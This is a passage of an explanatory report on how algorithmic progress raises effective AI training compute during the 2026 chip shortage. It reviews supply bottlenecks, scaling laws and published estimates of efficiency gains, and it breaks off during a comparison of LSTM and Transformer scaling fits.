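# How algorithmic progress raises effective compute when chip supply is limited

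## Effective compute and the limits on chip supply

Effective compute measures the computing power that goes into an artificial intelligence (AI) system, adjusted for the quality of its methods. It is physical compute, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform, multiplied by the efficiency with which algorithms and data turn those operations into capability. For most of the past fifteen years, both grew together. AI companies bought more and better chips, while their researchers found ways to get the same result from fewer operations, which the field calls algorithmic progress (or "software progress", since a good part of it comes from better data). In 2026 chipmakers could not keep up with orders. That makes efficiency more important, but past records give only indirect evidence of whether it would keep improving at its old rate if computing power stopped growing.

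### How a language model uses compute

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed series of multiplications and additions that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, chunks that are often part of a word. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Post-training is any later training to make the model more capable or useful, such as practice on problems with checkable answers. Inference is running the finished model to produce output.

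Compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, explains that each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token. Inference therefore takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token, plus some for relating the token to the text before it. Training takes about six, because working out the corrections takes roughly twice as much compute as making the prediction. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token (a design called mixture of experts), so it needs about 64 billion FLOP per token for inference. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5×10^26 FLOP. A single Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, would need about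 8,000 years at its rated 8-bit speed to perform that many operations.

Inference depends on fast memory as well as arithmetic. In the first stage, called prefill, the system reads the whole prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results for it. The speed of arithmetic limits this stage. In the second stage, called decode, the system generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's parameters and the stored results from memory again. Decode is usually limited by how fast data moves, so the arithmetic units are idle part of the time. A shortage of fast memory can therefore hold back AI services even when chips have spare arithmetic capacity.

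### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

More training compute makes the predictions better, and regularly enough that developers plan around it. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. In a simple form, with L for the error and C for the compute:

L(C) = E + a / C^b

Here E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants from the fit. The exponent b is small. If b were 0.15, for example, halving the removable part of the error would take about a hundred times the compute. Because reducing the error takes so much compute, a method that does the work of three times as many chips is very valuable.

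The compute-equivalent gain of such a method is the factor by which an older method's compute would have to increase to match it. If the old method needs 3×10^24 FLOP to reach a certain error and the new one needs 10^24, the gain is 3. In symbols, the gain g solves L_old(g × C) = L_new(C), where L is the error and C is the new method's compute. Epoch AI defines effective compute as g × C. A gain is meaningful only relative to a specified older method, so gains measured against different baselines can't be compared directly.

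A developer can use algorithmic progress to match an older model's capability with less compute or to train a more capable model with the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

The definition is simplest when g is the same for every size of training run, so that the new curve is the old one shifted left. Epoch AI calls this picture oversimplified because some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they give larger gains in larger runs. Choosing a measure for the vertical axis is also difficult. Prediction error is easy to measure but doesn't quite capture what people want from a model, and scores on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, can rise because developers tuned their models to the tests.

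### The growth arithmetic

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually come as "x times per year". The same rate can be expressed as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by half:

halving time = 12 × ln 2 / ln x

| Efficiency gain per year | Halving time | Gain after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 12 months | 4× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 9× |
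| 5× | 5.2 months | 25× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 100× |

All four rows are plausible. Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and it considers the 3× assumed in several analyses conservative. The growth of physical compute is easier to estimate. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the training compute of the most notable models has risen 4.1× a year since 2010. For frontier language models alone, Epoch AI estimates growth of about 5× a year since 2020.

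If training compute grows 4× a year and efficiency 3×, both cautious round numbers, effective compute grows 12× a year, or 144× over two years. If training compute stops growing because chip supply does, efficiency gains alone raise effective compute 9× in two years, and a developer would need about four and a half years to gain 144×. These results depend a good deal on the efficiency figure. If efficiency grows 10× a year, effective compute grows 1,600× over two years with growing training compute and 100× without it. If efficiency grows 2× a year, the totals are 64× and 4×. When training compute is growing, it accounts for 56% of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings, in the 3× case and 38% in the 10× case.

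Multiplying the two factors treats them as independent. It assumes that the 3× would continue with no additional chips, and there are reasons to doubt this. Researchers test their ideas by training models, so a fixed stock of chips limits the experiments as well as the final run. And to the extent that gains depend on scale, some of the measured 3× came from larger training runs and would end once runs stopped growing.

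Epoch AI notes, however, that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. This is only limited evidence that progress would continue without new chips. Developers publish little about how much compute they use for post-training, and the total stock of chips, which they also use to run experiments, kept growing throughout the year.

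### Supply and demand in late 2026

Measured in H100-equivalents, the usual unit, the world's capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, so a chip that is 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with perhaps 12 to 16 million of them installed and running.

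However, growth in the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has slowed from roughly 6× a year in 2023 to about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to data Epoch AI published in October 2026. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will approach it too. The slowdown may partly reflect a gap between product generations, because the data end in July, before Nvidia had recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips. In the following quarter, Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion, and Nvidia reported data center revenue up 110% from a year earlier.

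Demand for tokens seems to be growing faster than the capacity to generate them. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips could generate, for a model of fixed size, rises about 3.4× a year, while the number users consume rises about 10×. At those rates, if capacity were four times demand, demand would catch up in about fifteen months. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, where the low figure is for very long prompts. Potential demand from software engineers alone was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Shortages should therefore appear first in long tasks such as automated coding.

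The 10× is a rough proxy because it counts tokens from small and large models alike. As developers serve more requests from smaller models, ten times the tokens may not require ten times the computation. The supply figure also depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for agentic inference (models carrying out long, many-step tasks) grew 4.6× in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6×. The index used for that finding also includes memory and the links between chips.

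Rental prices are more direct evidence of scarcity. Old computing hardware normally gets cheaper to rent as better hardware arrives. But customers renewing multiyear rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Nvidia's interim chief executive in Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), and rates for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction. Token prices were falling at the same time.

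### Why chip production cannot catch up quickly

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the logic dies, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. TSMC then joins the parts on a thin slice of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps, and the slowest step has changed over time.

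Packaging was the first bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). After TSMC expanded packaging capacity, memory became the tightest constraint, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. Logic limited supply less in those years because AI companies could outbid phone and computer makers for it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but only about 12% of its advanced logic.

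The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) found in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that TSMC's production lines for its 3-nanometer process, which makes the newest AI chips, had been running near or above full capacity since late 2025, partly because the company was putting off maintenance. Customers had already booked the next process, 2-nanometer, through 2028. A new fabrication plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer.

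Memory supply has its own constraints. A gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and each new generation of AI chip carries more of it. The industry used to raise output without new plants by packing more bits onto each wafer, but that progress has stalled. Buyers are responding by signing very long contracts. Nvidia's purchase commitments reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months before, and the company attributed the increase mainly to multiyear memory deals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

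Suppliers could have built more capacity earlier but chose not to, for reasons that look sensible given their experience. Memory makers have gone bankrupt in past gluts, and chip manufacturers had overbuilt after the pandemic, when customers placed duplicate orders. CNAS notes that capital spending at TSMC and the main memory firms was lower in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as the AI boom began. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that five big cloud companies have tripled their capital spending since 2024, while some fifty hardware suppliers have raised theirs by half.

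Suppliers are now spending heavily, but the new capacity will take time to arrive. TSMC kept its 2026 budget at a record $60 to $64 billion and announced another 3-nanometer plant in Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. In April the company's chief executive, C. C. Wei, had said that supply would not meet demand until 2027. By October, according to 郑 (2026) in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, he said that the gap was still large, that customers kept raising their forecasts, and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

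Electric power is the remaining physical limit. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that one AI chip draws around 1,000 watts and that the world's AI data centers had a capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and CNAS judges that chips overtook it in 2026. A company that expects to lack electricity orders fewer chips, which gives manufacturers less reason to build chip factories.

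Chip designers have also used up one of the easier ways to make chips faster. Halving the bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, but AI arithmetic has already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which Epoch AI observes leaves little or no room for further reductions.

### Slower growth, a fixed stock and a shrinking stock

In the late-2026 chip shortage, supply is still rising quickly, but by less than buyers want. If a developer's training compute grew 2.5× a year instead of the previous 4×, an efficiency gain of 3× a year would still increase effective compute by a factor of 7.5 a year.

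The stock of chips would keep growing even if annual production stayed at its current level. The world's total roughly tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so around 13 million of those were new. Adding another 13 million every year would enlarge the stock by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third. Epoch AI notes that flat spending can also enlarge the stock for years, and that each dollar buys a better chip than before.

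The stock of chips stays fixed if deliveries only replace the chips going out of service, and shrinks if there are fewer deliveries than that. AI hardware generally lasts several years, and Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its totals because they make so little difference while shipments are growing. After the stock triples in a year, two-thirds of all chips are less than a year old. If production stopped completely, the stock would therefore stay roughly fixed for some time before it declined. A single company can lose compute much sooner if a rental contract ends or a government cuts off its access. If its stock shrank by 20% a year while efficiency kept improving 3× a year, its effective compute would still grow 2.4× a year.

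### Taking a larger share of existing chips

Frontier training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of chips, in part because some developers have taken a larger share of that stock. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to cloud customers, recommendation systems for ads and content, and smaller developers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which gives Anthropic much more compute without adding to the world's stock. Companies also reallocate compute internally. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI closed its video tool Sora in March 2026 to free computing power for other work.

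Developers can gain compute by increasing their share of the world's supply only until they hold all of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers who together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total would hold about 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five. They would reach the limit sooner if the stock of chips were fixed. A group holding a quarter of all chips could then quadruple its compute only once, by taking the rest, which would equal one year's growth at the old rate. For now, the leaders are still pulling ahead. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth in compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI.

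### How software stretches a stock of chips

A developer that can't buy more chips has to get more out of the ones it has. Better training methods, such as a new model design or a better balance between model size and amount of data, reduce the error a model reaches with a given number of FLOP. Developers can also reduce it by improving the data: they remove text that teaches the model little and add text, some of it written by other models, that targets the skills they want. Post-training makes an existing model more capable without repeating the pre-training run. More efficient serving reduces the arithmetic and memory traffic needed for each token, which frees chips for other users or for research. Better-chosen experiments let researchers find the next improvement with fewer or smaller test runs.

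## Statistical estimates from released models

Most estimates of how fast these methods improve come from existing models. A researcher collects models from several years, notes how much compute was used to train each one and how well it performs, and estimates how much of the improvement the extra compute can't explain. One way is to choose a level of capability and track, year by year, the smallest amount of compute that has reached it. Another is to fit a formula that predicts capability from compute and release date together, so that the date term gives the rate of progress. Both rely on models as they were actually trained, and nobody trained a 2015 model with a 2025 amount of compute for comparison.

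### Matching AlexNet with less compute

AlexNet was the best image classifier of 2012. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later open-source designs needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They re-implemented the designs and trained them from scratch on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute, which is a halving every 16 months, or about 1.7× a year. The saving came partly from fewer passes through the training images and partly from fewer operations per image.

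Hernandez and Brown's 44× estimate depends on the starting point. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes through the data, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated 30× instead. The estimate depends even more on the accuracy threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, repeated the exercise at several thresholds on ImageNet. The compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84%, and every 0.67 months for 88%. The last rate would be a gain of more than 200,000× a year, presumably because so few models had reached 88% that one or two efficient ones determined the estimated rate. Erdil and Besiroglu preferred to fit a single formula to all the models, which gave a halving time of 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

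### Adding the release date to a scaling law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did the same for language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which is the source of the 3× a year estimate that many later analyses assume. They gathered results for more than 400 models on three old collections of test text (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank), mostly from other people's papers. For 231 of the models, they had the prediction error, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data that the fit needed. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their training compute spans eight orders of magnitude.

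The starting point is a scaling law that separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

As before, L is the error and E the part that always remains. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with the publication year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

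N_eff = N × e^(p(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(q(Y − Y₀))

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

Under this formula, a model from 2020 performs like a larger model from 2015 trained on more data. The equivalent model size grows at an annual rate p, and the equivalent amount of data at an annual rate q. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate p + q, and the compute needed for a fixed error halves every ln 2 / (p + q) years. The researchers left out E, which their data could not determine, and found that this hardly affected the halving time.

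The researchers tried around 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. The preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, or an efficiency gain of a little under 3× a year. An early version of the paper has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, while the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. The published interval is the one to use, and Epoch AI attributes its greater width to updated data. It corresponds to annual gains from 1.5×, which would do little to make up for missing chips, to 64×, which would be many times the growth in chips.

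The central rate implies that better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as multiplying compute by 22,000. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it supplied 58% of the doublings in effective compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also divided the reduction in error between compute and algorithms using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages what each factor adds across every possible order of adding the factors. On this measure, more compute accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement and better algorithms for 5% to 40%.

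Algorithms accounted for a larger share of the improvement in the early years. They contributed about 41% of the gain from a 2012 recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time, to a better recurrent design (the LSTM) in 2016, but only 7% of the gain from a 2018 transformer, the design that replaced recurrent networks, to GPT-3. The most likely reason for the drop is that spending on compute rose sharply, since the fits show no slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2018. The introduction of the transformer was equivalent to using about 7× as much compute (interval 3× to 46×), or to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

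The 22,000× figure is an extrapolation far beyond any gain in the data set. It assumes that an improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor in a small run as in a large one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also fitted versions in which the exponents α and β change over time, so that the gain varies with scale, and these predicted the held-out models almost as well. The data are therefore not enough to tell whether progress was scale-invariant, and later experiments that rebuilt old training methods suggest that much of it depended on scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still pools the estimate with the image-recognition figure to set a baseline rate.

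### Broader measures of capability

Error on old test text reflects only pre-training. Newer estimates use benchmark scores, which also reflect some of the gains from post-training. But within a year or two, the best models usually get nearly everything on a benchmark right, and the scores no longer distinguish them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models, and fitted the formula

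score = σ(s × (c − d))

where c is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty, s how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Because many models took overlapping sets of tests, the fit can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common. Neither dates nor compute enter at this stage. They come in through a second formula:

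c = k × ln F + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models of different sizes trained in the same way. The data contained only three such families, LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, all from Meta and with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an annual efficiency gain of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6×.

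The result is very sensitive to k. A lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so better methods must explain more of the improvement. The k from Llama 2 gives a gain of 4× a year, while the k from Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much and were suspicious of it, but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their range across the three families is 1× to 50×. Other reasonable choices also change the central estimate. Estimating k from all the models together gives 2.7× a year, though this probably overstates k, because the models with more compute also had better methods. A regression on both compute and date gives 20×.

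*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. From the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the paper estimates that each doubling of training compute adds about 0.45 doublings to the time horizon. It then attributes to algorithms the growth in effective compute that physical compute does not explain. A horizon that doubles every seven months doubles 1.7 times a year, which would take about 3.8 doublings of effective compute. If physical compute grows 4× a year, it supplies two of those doublings, and algorithms must supply the other 1.8, or 3.4× a year. The paper's own calculation, which uses the compute of each model, gives 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval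 from about 2× to 37×.

The highest estimate uses the older fixed-capability method. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, combined Epoch AI's training compute figures with scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For every fifth point on the index, he drew a line through the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The median slope was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to levels with more data was about 60×. Most of the lines rest on two to eight models, and their slopes range from 2× to 30,000× a year. After considering other evidence, Scher's overall estimate was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

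He checked the result on two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher, which corresponds to a gain in training efficiency of roughly 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, which uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run. Higher inference compute therefore offset some of the saving in training compute, which is a poor trade for a developer whose chips are already busy serving users.

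| Source | Models | Method | Gain per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Fixed capability | 1.7× | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, from 2012 | Fitted formula | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | Fitted formula | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons, 2019–2025 | Fitted formula | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
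| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 combined benchmarks | Fitted formula | 6× | 1× to 50× (across families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 combined benchmarks | Fixed capability | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× (across levels) |
| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025 | Fixed capability | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted) | 2× to 30,000× (across levels) |
| Epoch AI | Review of earlier estimates | Judgment | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

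Anson Ho, the first author of both Ho papers, made Epoch AI's estimate of 10× a year in February 2026. It covers all training compute, including post-training, and he says it might change from one day to the next. He also points out that it looks odd over a longer period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are not that different. A simple comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 gives a lower rate, between 2× and 5× a year. The table seems to support "several times a year", but a more exact figure would be hard to defend.

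### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher set out to measure catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the efficiency gain available to the developer of the most capable model. It is much harder to observe, because measuring it requires knowing how well the old methods would have done with today's compute.

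Catch-up progress can be faster for several reasons. A follower can train on the outputs of the model it is trying to match (distillation). Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a new model, and a competitor reaches the same score with 10^25 by training on that model's answers. A fixed-capability estimate records a 10× gain because it counts only the competitor's own training run. But the competitor needed the first model, and the leading developer has no better model to copy. Followers also know that the capability can be reached, and often have some idea of how the leader did it.

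The first model to reach a given level may also have used more compute than necessary. A critic in the comments on Scher's post argued that his result came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are commonly thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without both models. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×. The critic withdrew that claim but still held that such a wide spread of slopes makes the method unreliable. They disagreed less in their forecasts for one capability level over the following year, where Scher's implied a 20× fall in compute and the critic's about 13×.

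Catch-up may not always be faster than progress at the frontier. Scher notes that if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, a better algorithm there could save an enormous amount of compute. It is also unclear how much of the measured gain comes from distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate of 6× a year, and including them barely changed the result, to 5×. But developers seldom disclose distillation, so the main estimate probably included some distilled models anyway.

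Fast catch-up progress means that a developer with few chips can soon reproduce last year's best model. It doesn't show how far a leading developer can get beyond its own best model on the chips it already has. If the leaders slowed down, catch-up progress would probably slow too, because followers would have fewer new models to learn from.

### Problems with the data

The samples are small, and some of them produce absurd rates of progress. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about a fifth of the training compute of Grok 4, which had appeared a month earlier and performed about as well. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month, it would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. Estimates from fitted formulas are also noisy, though the noise is less obvious. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues restricted their data to models other than transformers, the central halving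 time was 8.8 months, close to the main result, but the 95% interval ran from −31 to 35 months, so the data were compatible with no progress.

Training compute is often unknown, especially for the leading closed models, so Scher's main analysis leaves out OpenAI's o1. That model may well have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, the line for that level should start lower and fall more slowly. Scher's compute figures also generally leave out post-training. He thinks it came to less than 10% of pre-training compute for the great majority of his models, but Grok 4 is an exception. Where newer models use more post-training than older ones, leaving it out makes the newer models look more efficient than they are.

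Ho, Denain and colleagues tested how much tuning for benchmarks inflates scores by comparing benchmarks that AI companies report in their own announcements with benchmarks they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, compared with normal frontier progress of 0.55 units a year, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the test would miss a general shift in training towards the kinds of problems benchmarks contain, because that would raise scores on both groups.

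Measured algorithmic progress can depend on the choice of benchmark. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked at the scores that the best post-trained open models reach for a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period still described the best models of the next. On hard mathematics problems, the curve kept moving up. These results are consistent with large algorithmic progress at fixed compute in mathematics and almost none in general knowledge, but the study could easily have missed slow progress on the other four benchmarks. Each of its main comparisons was with the following three months, in which a gain of 3× a year amounts to only 1.3×.

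The yearly rate of algorithmic progress may also vary over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four capability measures rose two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among earlier ones.

### Better developers and their choice of compute

Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the fitted formulas. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made efficiency depend only on the date, which in effect assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill works out how the estimates become biased if methods differ between developers and each developer chooses its compute or data based partly on its own methods.

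If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the statistical fit credits data with some of the improvement that came from their methods, because it includes the amount of data but not the quality of methods. It then attributes too little improvement to the passage of time, so the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If the best developers use less data, perhaps because they can lead without it, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when data and quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5, and as 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously, since they depend on how much he let methods vary between developers.

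Some evidence suggests that the bias has made progress look faster than it was. In experiments that hold the methods fixed and vary the data, the exponent β in the scaling law is about 0.37, but the fit by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave about 0.04. Their estimate of progress in the use of data is a time coefficient divided by β, so a β nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too high. With the experimental β, effective data would have grown by about 1.1× a year instead of 2.5×. One would expect the fitted β to be too low if better developers used less data.

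Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and there are other explanations for the gap. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute it to the scale of the models in their data, but Ho has since described the objection as potentially devastating for his own paper. The newer formula-based estimates partly avoid the objection because they measure the effect of compute within families of models that share a training method, but they rest on only two or three families.

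### Estimates from years of growing compute

All of the language-model estimates use data from years in which training compute was growing several-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues came closest to controlling for this growth. They grouped models with similar training compute, followed the best in each group over time, and found that capability still rose by a median of 0.4 units a year, not far below the 0.55 units at the frontier. But their grouping controls only for the compute used in training runs, and the developers of later models also had more chips for experiments and larger models to distil from.

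There is a further problem with using any of these rates to predict what happens on a fixed stock of chips. Algorithmic progress in these studies is whatever compute fails to explain, and how one fills in that gap depends on the formula. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets the usual assumption, that capability C is the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute T, beside a deliberately extreme alternative:

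C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

In the alternative, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. If A and T both start at 1 and triple every year, both are 9 after two years, and capability is 81 under either formula. If T then stays at 9 while A triples again to 27, capability rises to 243 under the usual formula but stays at 81 under the alternative. Someone with data from only the first two years could not tell which formula was right.

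Whitfill and colleagues combine their estimate of 3.5× a year with a model in which progress in algorithms depends on the compute available for experiments. In this model, if growth in research compute halves, growth in the time horizon halves, and if research compute stops growing, the 3.5× gradually falls towards 1×. They assumed this dependence on experiments and did not measure it. They tested one of the model's predictions, that the time horizon rises steadily with training compute within a family of AI models. It held up reasonably well, but they acknowledge that other theoretical models make the same prediction.

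## Experiments that rebuild old training methods

Researchers can also measure algorithmic progress by rerunning an old training method and comparing it with a current one. This takes more work than fitting a formula to released models, but it can show how well the methods of 2017 would have performed with a later year's compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) rebuilt several generations of language-model training to find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. In small models, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. They argue that most of the rest appears only in large training runs, which would mean it came from growing compute as much as from better ideas.

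### Reverting one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or revert one component to measure what it contributes. They started from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and mostly current components, and swapped in alternatives one at a time. For each version, they tuned the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. They then compared how much compute the versions needed to reach an error of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

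| Component | Purpose | Change | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation function | Lets stacked layers represent more than straight-line relationships | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding | Supplies the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | After each block to before it | 1.87× |
| Optimizer | Turns errors into corrections | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |
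| Learning-rate schedule | Varies the size of corrections during training | Older schedules to cosine | Under 1.05× |

None of these changes doubles efficiency, and their combined gain is smaller than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer that used the older activation function, position encoding, normalization and schedule together. The product of the separate gains is 3.55×, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33× as efficient as the Retro one. From the LSTM, the design that came before the Transformer, to the modern Transformer, the product is 21.7× and the measured gain is 7.9×. This is probably because components from the same period work well together. An old component would then do worse in a modern model than it did in models of its own time, so swapping single components exaggerates how much they have improved.

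These totals depend somewhat on the estimation method. Lines fitted to many runs give 1.33× and 7.9×, while individual training curves give 2.7× and 5.9×. With either method, multiplying the gains that researchers report for individual tricks will probably overstate the gain from using them all.

Some changes were too hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other work: about 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. These bring the total efficiency gain for a small model to about 76× from 2012 to 2023. That is around 1.5× a year, or a doubling about every 21 months. Many forecasts assume 3× a year, which is a doubling every seven or eight months.

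### From the LSTM to the Transformer

The LSTM ("long short-term memory") processes text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. At each token, learned gates set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so chips can't process a passage's tokens in parallel.

The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, uses attention instead of a running memory. For each token, the model scores the earlier tokens for relevance and mixes in information from them according to those scores. During training it can do this for every position in the text at once, which suits chips that perform many operations in parallel. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

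Gundlach and colleagues used the same web text to train Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9× as much compute as the Transformer to reach an error of 5.3, and 29× as much to reach 4.4.

### Two curves with different slopes

Whether an improvement is scale-invariant (the same gain in every training run) or scale-dependent (a larger gain in larger runs) shows up in the exponents of the scaling laws. Gundlach and colleagues put the error that no amount of compute removes at 1.9. With R for the rest of the error and C for training compute, their fits are

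R_LSTM = 39.7 / C^0.067

R_Transformer = 86.2 / C^0.093

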